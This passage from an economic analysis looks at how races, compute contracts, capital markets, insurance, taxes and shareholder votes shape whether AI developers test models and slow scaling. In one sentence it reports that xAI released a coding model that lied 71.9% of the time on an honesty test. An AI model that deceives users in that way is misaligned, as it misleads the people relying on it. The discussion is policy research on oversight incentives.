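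s = μ / (e × n).

With two teams, μ = 1.5 and e = 1, safety is 0.75 and the risk of disaster is 25%. The formulas for better-informed teams give the other risks in this table, again with μ = 1.5.

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

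The risk falls when teams mind a rival's success less, and in this case it rises when more teams join. Letting teams know their own capability adds risk, because a team that knows it is weak will cut precautions to compensate. If all teams can see each other's capability, the leader takes risks only when the runner-up is close. When enmity is 0.5, this makes open information slightly safer than private information, but still more dangerous than no information.

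Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, analyse states that compete over a dangerous military technology. They find that states compete less when they learn they are far apart, but have more reason to cut corners when they learn they are close. They also find that a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of victory.

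This matters for disclosure rules because some facts that help the public also help competitors. Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads about a quarter of its AI research helps outsiders judge how quickly AI could start to improve itself, but also helps rivals judge how far ahead Anthropic may be. But both papers are about information on capability, so they give no reason to keep testing times or safeguards secret.

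The race that Armstrong and colleagues describe ends when somebody wins. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) instead examines when companies would choose to stop advancing. If stopping removes the danger, greater danger always shortens the race. But if existing models remain dangerous, a company that stops is still exposed to them, so it considers only how much risk its next step would add. A severe but constant risk then can't end the race. A higher risk at every stage even prolongs it, because companies have less of a future to protect. Fear of disaster should therefore slow developers only if they believe the next model is considerably more dangerous than the ones they already have.

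### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, offers a partial test of these ideas. It once committed the company to pause development if a model became dangerously capable before suitable safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that commitment.

In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher relays explanations from two people at the company. One of them, chief scientist Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". A race model would predict this, since a team that holds back alone mostly improves its rivals' chances of winning.

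Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, had a different concern. He said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding those capabilities could force a ruinous slowdown while competitors kept building. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Both men were defending the decision, but this part of the explanation is more credible because a company has little to gain by admitting that its safety rules put pressure on its safety tests. Tying money to test results creates a similar problem, because a lender that raises its interest rate whenever a developer finds a dangerous capability gives the developer a reason not to find one.

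In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued that companies would discard pledges like this one once they became inconvenient, because the investors and computing suppliers behind large training runs would not accept lower returns. Gallagher agrees that the pledge failed because it bound only Anthropic, but rejects the conclusion that companies should keep writing and judging their own rules. Gallagher thinks outsiders should set the standards and check them, as they do in financial accounting. Gallagher also objects that Anthropic had already written a separate, much thinner document to comply with California's law.

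Other developers have left costly promises in place but avoided keeping them. xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on an honesty test. Gallagher reports that a week after publishing the framework, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models.

These cases support the claim that competition weakens promises, but they provide less evidence about how companies behave. Anthropic's April freeze on changes to its training environments and its November delay both came after it had dropped the pledge. A company that no longer promises to pause may still do so when it sees a reason, but investors and rivals can't count on it, which gives rivals less reason to pause themselves.

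### What the computing contracts require

Anthropic has also made its suppliers promises that are much harder to withdraw. *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a September 29 Reuters report published by CNA, gives figures from the company's confidential prospectus.

| Supplier | Planned spending | Can Anthropic get out of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | $161.2 billion | Mostly not |
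| Google | At least $111.1 billion | No, it pays whether or not it uses the capacity |
| Amazon | $110 billion | No, on similar terms |
| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion | Mostly yes, with 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | Only if Microsoft breaks the contract |
| AMD | More than $20 billion | Not reported |

These amounts add up to the $518 billion in the headline. The Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts come to $413.7 billion, which matches the report that about 80% of the total is fixed.

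Anthropic's updated prospectus later disclosed a much larger total of $895.4 billion in commitments, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, which relays Fortune. That total runs to 2045, while the $518 billion covers about a decade. It also follows new deals. By October, the agreements with SpaceX, xAI's parent, had grown by $36 billion to as much as $120.5 billion. On October 26, Anthropic announced a $63 billion arrangement in which a new company will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic.

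Reports also differ in what they count. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* lists $417 billion of agreements and another $125 billion to $150 billion of reserved capacity. If the September figure left out all of the reserved capacity and both October additions, these would explain up to $249 billion of the $377 billion difference. The press reports don't explain the rest. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that the total was blacked out in the version of the prospectus that Anthropic filed on October 26. Estimates from that week, such as MarketWatch's $807 billion, are therefore journalists' own sums.

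The larger total does not necessarily mean more pressure in the near future. Spread evenly, $518 billion over ten years is about $52 billion a year, and $895.4 billion over twenty is about $45 billion. To judge whether Anthropic can afford to slow down, an investor needs to know how much is due each year and how much of that Anthropic can cancel.

Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered the equipment. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $68 billion at an annual rate, so revenue must grow by about half just to cover those five deals. Most of that revenue depends on usage, while most of the computing bill is fixed, so a fall in sales would reduce profits by almost the same amount.

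One contract penalises slow growth directly. Anthropic may pay for some of its Broadcom leases by issuing up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are debt that can turn into shares. UA.News reports that the interest rate rises from 9% to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. On the full amount, the increase would add $1.68 billion a year in interest. The notes could also convert at 85% of the share price. Their holder would then receive $49.4 billion of shares for $42 billion of debt, at the expense of the other shareholders.

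However, the contracts are a financial strain when sales slow, and slower training does not necessarily mean slower sales. Less than a third of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers, and most of the rest on training, research and internal use. If it paused a training run, it would still pay for the chips, but it could use them to serve customers it now turns away. A short pause might even increase revenue for a while. The company also had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before its stock-market listing.

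### What a delay might cost

The cost of holding back a new AI model depends mostly on how much of the company's growth comes from that model. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 47% from the previous quarter, according to Israel National News. The table compares two more quarters of 47% growth with slower growth during a delay.

| Quarterly growth during the delay | First quarter | Second quarter | Revenue forgone |
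|---|---|---|---|
| 47% (no effect) | $24.9 billion | $36.6 billion | None |
| 40% | $23.7 billion | $33.2 billion | $4.6 billion |
| 23.5% | $20.9 billion | $25.9 billion | $14.8 billion |
| 0% | $17.0 billion | $17.0 billion | $27.7 billion |

The $27.7 billion is an upper-end illustration for a two-quarter delay. It assumes that growth would otherwise have stayed at 47% a quarter, although it had already slowed from roughly 150% the quarter before. If growth would have fallen to 30% anyway, Anthropic would forgo $16.8 billion in a complete halt. The $27.7 billion figure also assumes that existing models would bring in no new business and that Anthropic would have had enough computing power to serve more than twice as much demand. However, it leaves out losses from customers who switch to a rival during the delay and never return.

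Revenue also overstates the loss of profit. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of the year, Anthropic kept about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after the costs of serving customers, partner fees and marketing. At that rate, $27.7 billion of revenue would leave about $18.3 billion after those costs.

That is about 300 times the $60 million gap in the testing example, so an incentive that closes the smaller gap would do almost nothing to make a six-month delay attractive. But it is less than 1% of the value of a $2 trillion company. A delay that cut the risk of a company-destroying disaster by one percentage point would be worth $20 billion to shareholders, slightly more than it cost them. So even at the upper end, a long delay could be in shareholders' interest if they believed the risk was real and the delay would reduce it.

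OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, thinks the cost is much lower. She told CNBC on September 15 that slower releases of advanced models would not undermine the company's revenue growth. Hürriyet Daily News reports that she argued existing AI would still offer the world a "massive" amount of intelligence if progress stopped now. Her argument is plausible, since many businesses are still learning to use the models they have. But OpenAI was negotiating with investors at the time, so she had good reason to reassure them. The company's recent growth doesn't show whether she is right, because it kept releasing new models.

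Her claim was also about releases, not scaling. In October, Friar said that OpenAI was holding back a new model to do more safety work, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar Sees Cybersecurity As Potential 'Big Driver' Of Business*. She added that the delay involved no major shift of computing power towards safety, and that total spending on computing was rising, partly to pay for frontier research. A late release may well do little harm to a company that keeps training in the meantime. A pause in training would give rivals time to catch up, and Friar did not claim that OpenAI could withstand that.

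## Changing the price of capital, insurance and computing

Investors can try to charge careless developers more for capital, insurers can charge them higher premiums, and governments can tax or ration computing power. An incentive far too weak to make a six-month delay attractive could still cover the cost of thorough testing.

### Why other buyers undo divestment

Berk and van Binsbergen (2023), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, explain how selling a company's shares is supposed to hurt it. Sellers must accept a lower price to attract buyers, which raises the company's cost of capital. Suppose a share pays its owner $5 a year forever. At a price of $50, it returns 10% a year. If sellers push the price down to $49, a new buyer earns 10.2%, and the company has to offer the same return when it next issues shares. A project that returns 10.1% is then no longer worth building.

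But the higher return attracts investors who don't mind what the company does, and their purchases push the price most of the way back up. According to Berk and van Binsbergen, the effect that remains depends on the share of wealth that belongs to socially conscious investors (s), the share of companies they avoid (d), and the correlation between the returns of the avoided companies and the rest of the market (ρ). Standard portfolio theory leads to a formula with these inputs:

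Δr = P × V × d × s/(1 − s) × (1 − ρ²)

Here Δr is the rise in the avoided companies' cost of capital. P is the extra yearly return that investors require for holding shares instead of safe bonds, and V is the variance of the avoided shares' returns divided by the variance of the whole market's. If 2% of investors avoid a quarter of the market, the other 98% must raise their holdings of those shares from 25% to about 25.5% of their portfolios. They want a higher return for the extra risk, but they can offset most of it by holding less of the other shares, which move in much the same way. The term 1 − ρ² is the part of the risk they can't offset.

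In *The Impact of Impact Investing* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025), Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that divestment raises the cost of capital by 0.44 basis points. They put socially conscious investing at less than 2% of US stock-market wealth and the avoided companies at about a quarter of all companies, with returns very highly correlated with the rest of the market's. The formula gives nearly the same answer, 0.41 basis points, if P is 6%, V is 1 and ρ is 0.93. With those inputs, investors with about 71% of all stock-market wealth would have to stay away to raise the cost of capital by 50 basis points. When Berk and van Binsbergen used a trade group's much higher estimate of ESG money, they got 8 basis points, which they still consider too small to affect companies' investment decisions, according to *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies* (Stanford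 Graduate School of Business).

Advisor Perspectives' *The Dubious Financial Impact of Impact Investing* (2022) cites evidence of a larger effect. In one 2019 study, a one-standard-deviation fall in a company's ESG characteristics was associated with expected returns 13 basis points a month higher, or about 1.6 percentage points a year, which is more than 300 times the 0.44 basis points. However, this premium may not come only from investors refusing to hold companies with poor ESG scores, because those companies may also face lawsuits or new laws, and any investor would want compensation for that risk.

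AI developers make up a smaller part of the market than the companies in these estimates, but their shares may be more volatile and harder to replace with others. Suppose they are 5% of the market, with twice its volatility (so V is 4) and a correlation of 0.7. If 2% of investors avoid them, their cost of capital rises by about 1.2 basis points. This is nearly three times the effect on an ordinary "dirty" company, but still tiny.

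### How companies respond to more expensive money

Even if investors managed to raise the cost of capital, companies might respond by behaving worse. In *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, Hartzmark and Shue (2026) measure "impact elasticity", the change in a company's environmental impact when its cost of capital changes. The Evidence-Based Investor reports that when a high-emission company's cost of capital rose by one percentage point, its emissions rose by 6.2 tonnes per million dollars of sales, or by four to five tonnes using other measures of financing costs. Low-emission companies showed no statistically significant response.

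Green companies have few emissions left to cut. The average brown company emits 257 times as much per dollar of sales as the average green one, so if their sales are equal, a 1% cut by the brown company prevents more than twice the green company's total emissions. Hartzmark and Shue therefore criticise investors who reward percentage reductions, because doing so favours companies whose emissions are already small.

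Brown companies probably respond this way because a company short of cash keeps running its old plant instead of paying for a cleaner one. But these are associations, and a failing business could produce them without deciding against a cleaner plant. If its sales collapse while its furnaces keep running, lenders will charge it more interest and its emissions per dollar of sales will rise.

A frontier developer short of cash could skip tests to reach its customers sooner, which would make its models less safe. It could also buy fewer chips, which would slow its scaling. A cash shortage is more likely to slow an AI developer's scaling than to reduce a steelmaker's pollution, because the steelmaker can keep running a furnace it already owns, while the developer has to keep buying computing power to stay at the frontier. Cheap capital for "green" AI companies could be wasted on companies that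 have no dangerous models to test, such as makers of scheduling software.

### Paying for a project that would otherwise lack money

Investors can do more by paying for a change that wouldn't happen without them. Oehmke and Opp, and separately Green and Roth, have developed theories of investors who do this. In a hypothetical example, a small developer can build a model in two ways:

| | Hurried version | Careful version |
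|---|---|---|
| Cost now | $400 million | $500 million |
| Income in a year | $480 million | $540 million |
| Return | 20% | 8% |
| Harm to strangers | $80 million | None |

Ordinary investors require 10%, so they will fund only the hurried version. They get back $440 million, and the developer's owners keep $40 million.

A social investor could put $100 million into the careful version and accept only $60 million back. Ordinary investors would then supply the other $400 million and receive their $440 million, and the owners would still keep $40 million. The social investor could have got $110 million back elsewhere, so it gives up $50 million to prevent $80 million of harm.

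This works only if the contract specifies the careful version, because otherwise the developer could take the cheap money and build the hurried one. It also fails if ordinary investors would have funded the careful version anyway, since the social investor's $50 million would not change what the developer builds. An investor who only wants a clean portfolio would avoid the developer and leave ordinary investors to fund the hurried version.

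### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic had no trouble raising money when it listed in November 2026. According to Khaleej Times, it first set a price range of $70 to $78 a share, but the 980 million shares in the offering sold at $83 each. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) puts the proceeds at $81.3 billion, a record for an initial public offering. Chip and cloud companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately. Investors had reportedly ordered about six times the number of shares available, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. If the investors behind half of those orders had stayed away in protest, the remaining orders would still have covered the offering about three times, though perhaps at a lower price.

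*Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50, rose as high as $114.99 and closed at just over $97, about $14 above the offer price of $83. A rise of 0.44 basis points in the cost of capital lowers the price of the share that pays $5 forever by about 0.04%, which is less than four cents on an $83 share. Anthropic's managers would never have noticed an effect of that size amid that day's price changes.

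Khaleej Times cites an estimate by the analytics firm Intropic that index funds would buy up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year. These funds hold whatever is in the index rather than choosing companies, so a campaign about AI safety would have to persuade the index provider or the funds' customers.

Lenders may have more reason to discourage risk-taking, because they share in a company's losses but not in its gains beyond the agreed interest. That reason is weaker when suppliers take over part of the lenders' risk, as some have. In the $63 billion arrangement for Broadcom equipment, banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company that leases the equipment to Anthropic. UA.News reports that if Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom will cover any shortfall between the equipment's sale price and 72.5% of the outstanding amount. If $10 billion were outstanding and the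 equipment sold for $5 billion, Broadcom would pay $2.25 billion, and the lenders would lose $2.75 billion instead of $5 billion.

Such a guarantee gives lenders less reason to ask how Anthropic runs its tests. Broadcom has more reason to ask, but it also earns more when Anthropic expands. Google and AMD tie part of their funding to Anthropic's leases or to the start-up of their equipment. These investors and suppliers already attach conditions to their money, but the conditions reward growth.

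### What ten basis points would cost

If investors charged a careless developer an extra 10 basis points, the added cost on the $518 billion of planned computing in Anthropic's confidential prospectus would be $518 million a year. That is less than 0.8% of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue of $68 billion.

Even this is too high for the first years, because Anthropic doesn't have to raise $518 billion at once. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives a newer total from a November 10 filing, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September.

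| Sum financed | Extra yearly cost at 0.44 basis points | Extra yearly cost at 10 basis points |
|---|---|---|
| $70.7 billion (due within 12 months) | $3.1 million | $70.7 million |
| $518 billion (September figure) | $22.8 million | $518 million |
| $900.9 billion (November figure) | $39.6 million | $900.9 million |

In the testing example from the first section, a developer that tested its model lost $60 million. An extra charge of $70.7 million would be just enough to make it test, if investors dropped the charge once it had done so. But the earlier estimate of the profit lost to a six-month delay was as high as $18.3 billion, and even $518 million is only about 3% of that. Anthropic could also avoid the charge for a while by paying its bills from its cash and short-term investments. These totalled about $132 billion at the end of September, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports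 $567 million loss* (2026).

### Risk-adjusted value and the $330 billion

Investors might also reward testing because it reduces risk. Tomei and colleagues calculate risk-adjusted value by subtracting λσ from the expected return, where λ is risk aversion and σ is the standard deviation. In the testing example, cutting the chance of a $2 billion loss from 2% to 1% lowers the standard deviation of that loss from $280 million to $199 million. With a λ of 0.5, that reduction is worth about $40 million to investors, on top of the $20 million fall in the expected loss. Testing would then be worth about $60 million, which is more than its $50 million cost but not enough to also cover the $30 million of profit lost to a rival.

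However, this calculation treats the incident as the company's only risk. Suppose the developer's profit already has a standard deviation of $1 billion from unrelated risks. The variances of independent risks add, so testing reduces the total standard deviation only from $1,038 million to $1,020 million. At λ = 0.5 this reduction is worth about $9 million, and the value of testing falls to $29 million. Shareholders who own many companies would value the reduction even less, unless an incident at one developer also hurt the other companies they own.

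The standard deviation also counts unexpected gains as risk. A 1% chance of earning an extra $2 billion has the same standard deviation as a 1% chance of losing $2 billion, so a developer could reduce it by giving up a possible breakthrough instead of preventing an accident. A safety incentive would have to use the expected size of losses, including losses to people outside the company.

Tomei and colleagues also argue that using 1% of managed assets to encourage responsible AI could mobilise about $330 billion. They add up $5 trillion in hedge funds, $5 trillion in private equity, $11 trillion in sovereign wealth funds and $12 trillion in US pension funds. The addition is correct, but the total counts some money twice because pension funds and sovereign wealth funds invest partly through hedge funds and private equity.

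They compare the $330 billion with the $46 million that the charity Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety in 2023, but concede that the two are not comparable. The first is invested money that its owners expect back with a profit, and the second is one year's spending. If investors gave up half a percentage point of return on the $330 billion, they could pay for $1.65 billion of safety work a year, 36 times the charity's grants. If they only moved the money into the shares of careful developers, those developers would receive nothing until they issued new shares. The divestment formula, with the same inputs as before, implies that a boycott by 1% of investors would raise the targeted companies' cost of capital by about 0.2 basis points.

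### How insurance could reward precautions

An insurer can put more direct pressure on a developer than a shareholder can, because it has to pay when something goes wrong. But insurance can weaken the developer's reason to be careful. If an insurer covers the developer's entire $2 billion loss in the testing example for a flat premium of $30 million, testing no longer saves the developer anything. A discount for tested models, as in the first section, would restore the $20 million reward. The insurer could also refuse to cover untested models, or make the developer pay the first part of any loss, known as a deductible. With a $500 million deductible and a flat premium, testing would save the developer $5 million.

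Tomei and colleagues illustrate the idea with owners of commercial buildings, who responded to rising premiums by replacing roofs and making other improvements. Insurers have many years of claims data on roofs and can inspect them. They have little loss history for AI, and a developer may be unable to explain its model's behaviour.

Losses from AI may also occur together, because many companies use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $10 million loss. If their risks are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $100 million. If all of them depend on one model, the expected loss is the same, but a single fault could produce 1,000 claims and cost $10 billion. The insurer must hold capital against that possibility, and it will include the cost of doing so in its premiums.

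Tomei and colleagues cite insurance against cyberattacks as a precedent. They argue that it leads companies to strengthen their defences, because insurers offer discounts for good security and reject applicants with poor security, but they don't test this claim. If an insurer rejects the 40 least secure of 100 applicants, the 60 it insures will have better security than the rest, even if no company has improved its defences. To show that insurance improves security, a researcher would have to follow similar companies before and after some of them bought cover, and count break-ins as well as the precautions that companies list on their application forms.

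### Exclusions and the limits of cover

The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* describes how traditional insurance policies at first covered cyberattacks without mentioning them. Insurers then wrote exclusions, and a separate market for cyber policies developed. AI insurance appears to be following the same pattern. Bloomberg Law reports that by mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 US states.

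An insurance exclusion rewards precautions only if companies can avoid it by taking them. A clause that excludes all generative AI applies equally to careful and careless companies, although it may persuade both to use less AI. Some of the new AI policies come closer to rewarding care, because they cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, or exclude systems that the customer can't explain. Excluding systems that the customer can't explain could rule out most frontier models, since Anthropic concedes that developers can't fully control what their models do.

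When insurers refuse to cover businesses that use AI, those businesses may ask the developer to carry the risk. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic has given some uncapped promises of compensation. Sellers also reports that the cost of insuring its directors and officers was rising, and that its insurance did not pay all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. A developer with uncapped promises and incomplete insurance has a stronger financial reason to prevent the losses those promises cover, but the promises don't cover people who have no contract with it.

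Anthropic told investors that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole industry, "may have sufficient capacity or expertise" to cover the harm in the worst cases. Suppose insurers will cover only the first $1 billion of the developer's $2 billion loss. Testing then reduces a fair premium from $20 million to $10 million. The developer still bears the second billion, or the victims do if it goes bankrupt first.

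Tomei and colleagues suggest that catastrophe bonds could add insurance capacity. Investors lend money that sits in a separate account and earns them interest. If a specified disaster occurs, the insurer keeps the money to pay claims; otherwise, investors get it back. On a $1 billion bond with a 2% yearly chance of disaster, investors would want at least $20 million a year in extra interest. If tests cut the chance to 1%, they would want at least $10 million. The interest rate on a bond for a single developer would therefore indicate to the public how dangerous investors think that developer is. A bond that covered disasters at any developer would reveal much less about each one and give each little reason to improve.

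The disaster that triggers a bond's payout is hard to define. A bond might pay out if a certain number of computers stop working for a day, for example, but that trigger would miss the damage if an AI model stole money instead. Tomei and colleagues cite the 2024 failure of CrowdStrike's security software as a case in which such triggers did not match actual losses. Bonds also could not compensate anyone for human extinction.

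### Taxes, subsidies and deposits on computing

Governments can set a price directly, without having to persuade investors or insurers. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) surveys the options, though it aims to reduce energy use and help smaller companies rather than make models safer. One option is a Pigouvian tax, which charges a company for the harm it does to others. A government could tax a data centre's electricity, its carbon emissions or the number of operations it performs. Economists have also proposed a "token tax" on the text that companies' models produce for customers. Another proposal would tax data centres $0.052 per kilowatt-hour, or about $456 million a year for one that draws a steady gigawatt. Bornstein and Bedi object that such a tax would charge data centres the same rate whether or not their energy is clean, and would encourage companies to move abroad.

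Figures from Tom's Hardware can be used to estimate the effect of a tax on computing. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, so a 10% tax would have cost it $895 million, or 5.5% of its revenue. In the second quarter, the tax would have reduced its revenue per dollar spent on computing from $2.08 to $1.89. That ratio varies widely between uses, but a tax of this size would be unlikely to stop a company from buying more computing power when it already turns customers away for lack of it.

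A flat tax on computing would also be a poor way to reward testing, because tests use computing too. A government could exempt safety work, but developers would then gain by relabelling other work as safety. A $60 million subsidy for testing would close the gap in the example, but the government would need someone to check the tests and would also pay developers that had planned to test anyway.

Bornstein and Bedi mention a refundable deposit. The developer would pay it before training and get it back with interest if its model caused no safety problems within a set time. If testing lowers the chance of an incident by one percentage point, the deposit would have to be $6 billion to make testing worth another $60 million to the developer. The government would only have to establish whether an incident had happened and which model caused it, not judge the tests. But small developers might be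 unable to raise the deposit, and any developer would have a strong reason to hide an incident until it had its money back.

### Tradable permits

Bornstein and Bedi themselves propose a system of permits. Under an ordinary cap-and-trade scheme for pollution, a government issues a fixed number of allowances, and companies can sell the ones they don't use. The cap fixes the quantity of pollution and lets the price vary, whereas a tax does the reverse.

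In their version, every company above a certain level of computing would receive free yearly allowances for the energy it uses to run models for customers. The number of allowances is

A = O × B × C

where O is the company's recent computing use, B is a benchmark for energy per unit of computing, and C is an adjustment that the government can make for each company. Two invented companies show how trade would work, with B at 0.9 and C at 1.

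| | Company X | Company Y |
|---|---|---|
| Units of computing | 100 | 100 |
| Energy per unit | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Allowances received | 90 | 90 |
| Allowances needed | 80 | 120 |
| Result | 10 to sell | 30 short |

Company Y can buy only 10 allowances from X, so it must become more efficient, cut its computing or pay a heavy penalty. Companies could also save unused allowances for later years.

Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies would use less computing under their scheme than without it. In their model, a company does better with more computing, but each additional unit helps less than the last. It uses

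x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

units of computing, where a is the cost of a unit, b is the permit price, and k describes how quickly performance improves. With k = 1 and a = 0.01, a company uses 10 units if there are no permits. If permits also cost 0.01 per unit, it uses about 7.

The proof takes each company's allowances as fixed, but in the proposed scheme they grow with its computing use, so an efficient company would gain more spare allowances by expanding. If X doubles its computing to 200 units, it eventually receives 180 allowances and needs only 160, which leaves it with 20 to sell instead of 10. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall as companies become more efficient, and total computing to fall with it. But if the benchmark and a company's energy use per unit both drop by a tenth, its allowances still cover the same amount of computing, so the scheme limits wasteful energy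 use without limiting growth.

They do answer several objections, arguing that free allowances would give companies less reason to move abroad, that larger companies would not have to turn away existing users, and that small, efficient companies could earn money by selling spare permits. They leave two other objections largely unanswered. The first is that regulation slows growth and innovation, and they reply only that the rules must not be too expensive for small companies. The second is that national security may require a country to develop AI as fast as it can. They accept that a realistic scheme must protect national security, but do not say how much it could slow development and still do so.

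The scheme leaves out training, which is the larger problem for anyone who wants to slow scaling. Bornstein and Bedi think a cap on all computing would be unrealistic and would damage research. But a cap only on computing used to serve customers would not cover the training, research and internal use that make up roughly two-thirds of Anthropic's computing costs, and it might even free chips for training. Greater efficiency could also speed up scaling. Bornstein and Bedi praise the Chinese developer DeepSeek for coming close to the best models with much less computing, but a developer with plenty of chips could use the same methods to train a more capable model. To slow scaling, a permit scheme would need a fixed total that covered training, and the government would have to lower that total as methods improved. The scheme would also need inspectors who could tell a training run from other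 work, and some way to deal with developers in countries that had not joined.

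## Shareholder votes, investor engagement and control of the board

An investor who sells a developer's shares in protest gives up the votes, while one who keeps them can propose a resolution, vote against a director or press the managers in private. These methods don't depend on raising the developer's cost of capital, so they might succeed where divestment barely moves the share price. But at several AI developers, the founders can outvote all other shareholders.

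### How shareholders press a company

A resolution is a proposal that shareholders vote on, usually at the annual meeting. For example, a resolution might ask Alphabet to publish a new model's test results at least two weeks before releasing it. Under the US rules in force in 2025, anyone who had owned $2,000 of a company's shares for three years, or $25,000 for one year, could file a resolution. The company can keep it off the ballot for certain reasons, such as interfering in ordinary business decisions. Most resolutions are advisory, so a board may ignore even one that wins a majority. To have any effect, a resolution must reach the ballot, win enough votes to worry the directors, and ask for something specific enough that shareholders can check whether the company did it.

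Votes on directors have more legal force, but an unhappy shareholder often has no other candidate to vote for. To replace a director, investors must nominate a rival and win most of the votes. On a board of seven, they need four seats before they can instruct managers to delay a release.

Private engagement costs less and lets managers give way without a public defeat. The investor needs a threat, such as a vote against the chairman, bad publicity or a refusal to join the next funding round. Outsiders rarely learn what anyone said in the meetings, so the investor can easily take credit for a change the company had already planned.

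A campaign's success rate is a poor measure of its effect, because some companies would have acted without it. Suppose an investor asks 50 software companies to publish a safety framework, and 20 do so within a year. If 15 of 50 similar companies that the investor never contacted also publish one, the success rate is 40%, but the estimated effect is only 10 percentage points. That estimate is still too high if the investor chose companies it expected to agree. Publishing a framework also does not by itself change a company's conduct.

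### Exit and voice

Economists call selling shares "exit" and voting or engagement "voice". Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales have compared the two in economic theory. In the testing example from the first section, testing costs the developer's owners $60 million and spares customers and strangers $80 million of expected harm. A shareholder who owns a millionth of the company loses $60 if it tests. If she votes as though her vote were decisive, she weighs that $60 against $80 million of other people's losses, so she needs to care about others only very slightly to vote for testing. An investor with 5% of the company would lose $3 million, and would vote for testing only if preventing a dollar of harm to others were worth at least about 4 cents to her.

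If the small shareholder sells instead, the developer still doesn't test, and the buyer may not care about testing. Suppose people who favour testing own 60% of the shares, enough to win a vote. If some of them sell 25% of the company's shares to indifferent investors, only 35% of the votes remain in favour and the resolution fails. Selling does much less harm to the campaign for testing if the resolution would have failed anyway.

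Some investors would not even lose money by voting for testing. An index fund might own a millionth of the developer, its rival and its customers. It would lose $60 on the developer, but gain $30 from the rival's extra profit and $30 from the customers' smaller losses. It breaks even before anyone counts the strangers, some of which may be companies it also owns. (The sum is less favourable if the rival or the customers are private companies that the fund can't buy.)

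In *State Officials’ Letter to Asset Managers*, Cohen, Ma and colleagues (2025), a group of 17 state and city officials, apply similar reasoning to public pension funds. They point out that the 100 largest companies make up more than 70% of the US stock market's value, so a large fund can hardly avoid owning them. They want asset managers to keep voting and engaging with companies on such funds' behalf. They were replying to other state officials who, by their account, wanted managers to be passive.

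The example assumes that shareholders know what they are voting on, which makes voting look more effective than it is. A small shareholder's vote almost never decides the outcome, so they have little reason to study a developer's test results. Fund managers cast many of the votes on behalf of savers whose views they may not know. Shareholders who want faster scaling can also use their votes to push for it.

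### Votes that founders can't lose

Shareholders have put proposals about AI to a vote at Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon. No single holder has a majority of the votes at Microsoft or Amazon, but Mark Zuckerberg has one at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have had one at Alphabet. The table shows how much this affects the results when the founders vote against a resolution and every shareholder votes.

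| Founders' share of the votes | Highest possible result | Result if 60% of the other votes are in favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 60% |
| 50.1% (as at Anthropic) | 49.9% | 29.9% |
| 80% (roughly as at SpaceX) | 20% | 12% |

In the last row, even a 12% result means that most of the votes not held by the founders were cast for the resolution. Dividing the result by the share of votes that the founders don't hold gives the level of support among outside shareholders. Managers who care about their reputation might respond to that figure, but they don't have to, because nobody can remove them.

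Meta's record on children's safety suggests that founder control can also be bad for shareholders. For years the company resisted activists who tried to raise the subject at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The activists had identified a real financial risk, but their votes did not force Meta to deal with it. This case is easy to pick out in hindsight, though, and a fair test would also count the activ
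ists' warnings that came to nothing.

Getting a shareholder proposal onto the ballot has also become harder. In November 2025, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, said that for the coming season they would stop reviewing most company requests to leave out a proposal. Companies could largely rely on their own judgement that they had a good reason to exclude one. The Comptroller of Maryland's *Comptroller Lierman Joins Fiscal Officers Warning Securities and Exchange Commission* (2025) describes how 17 state fiscal officers protested, calling on the SEC to reverse its recent restrictions and warning of more risk for public pension funds.

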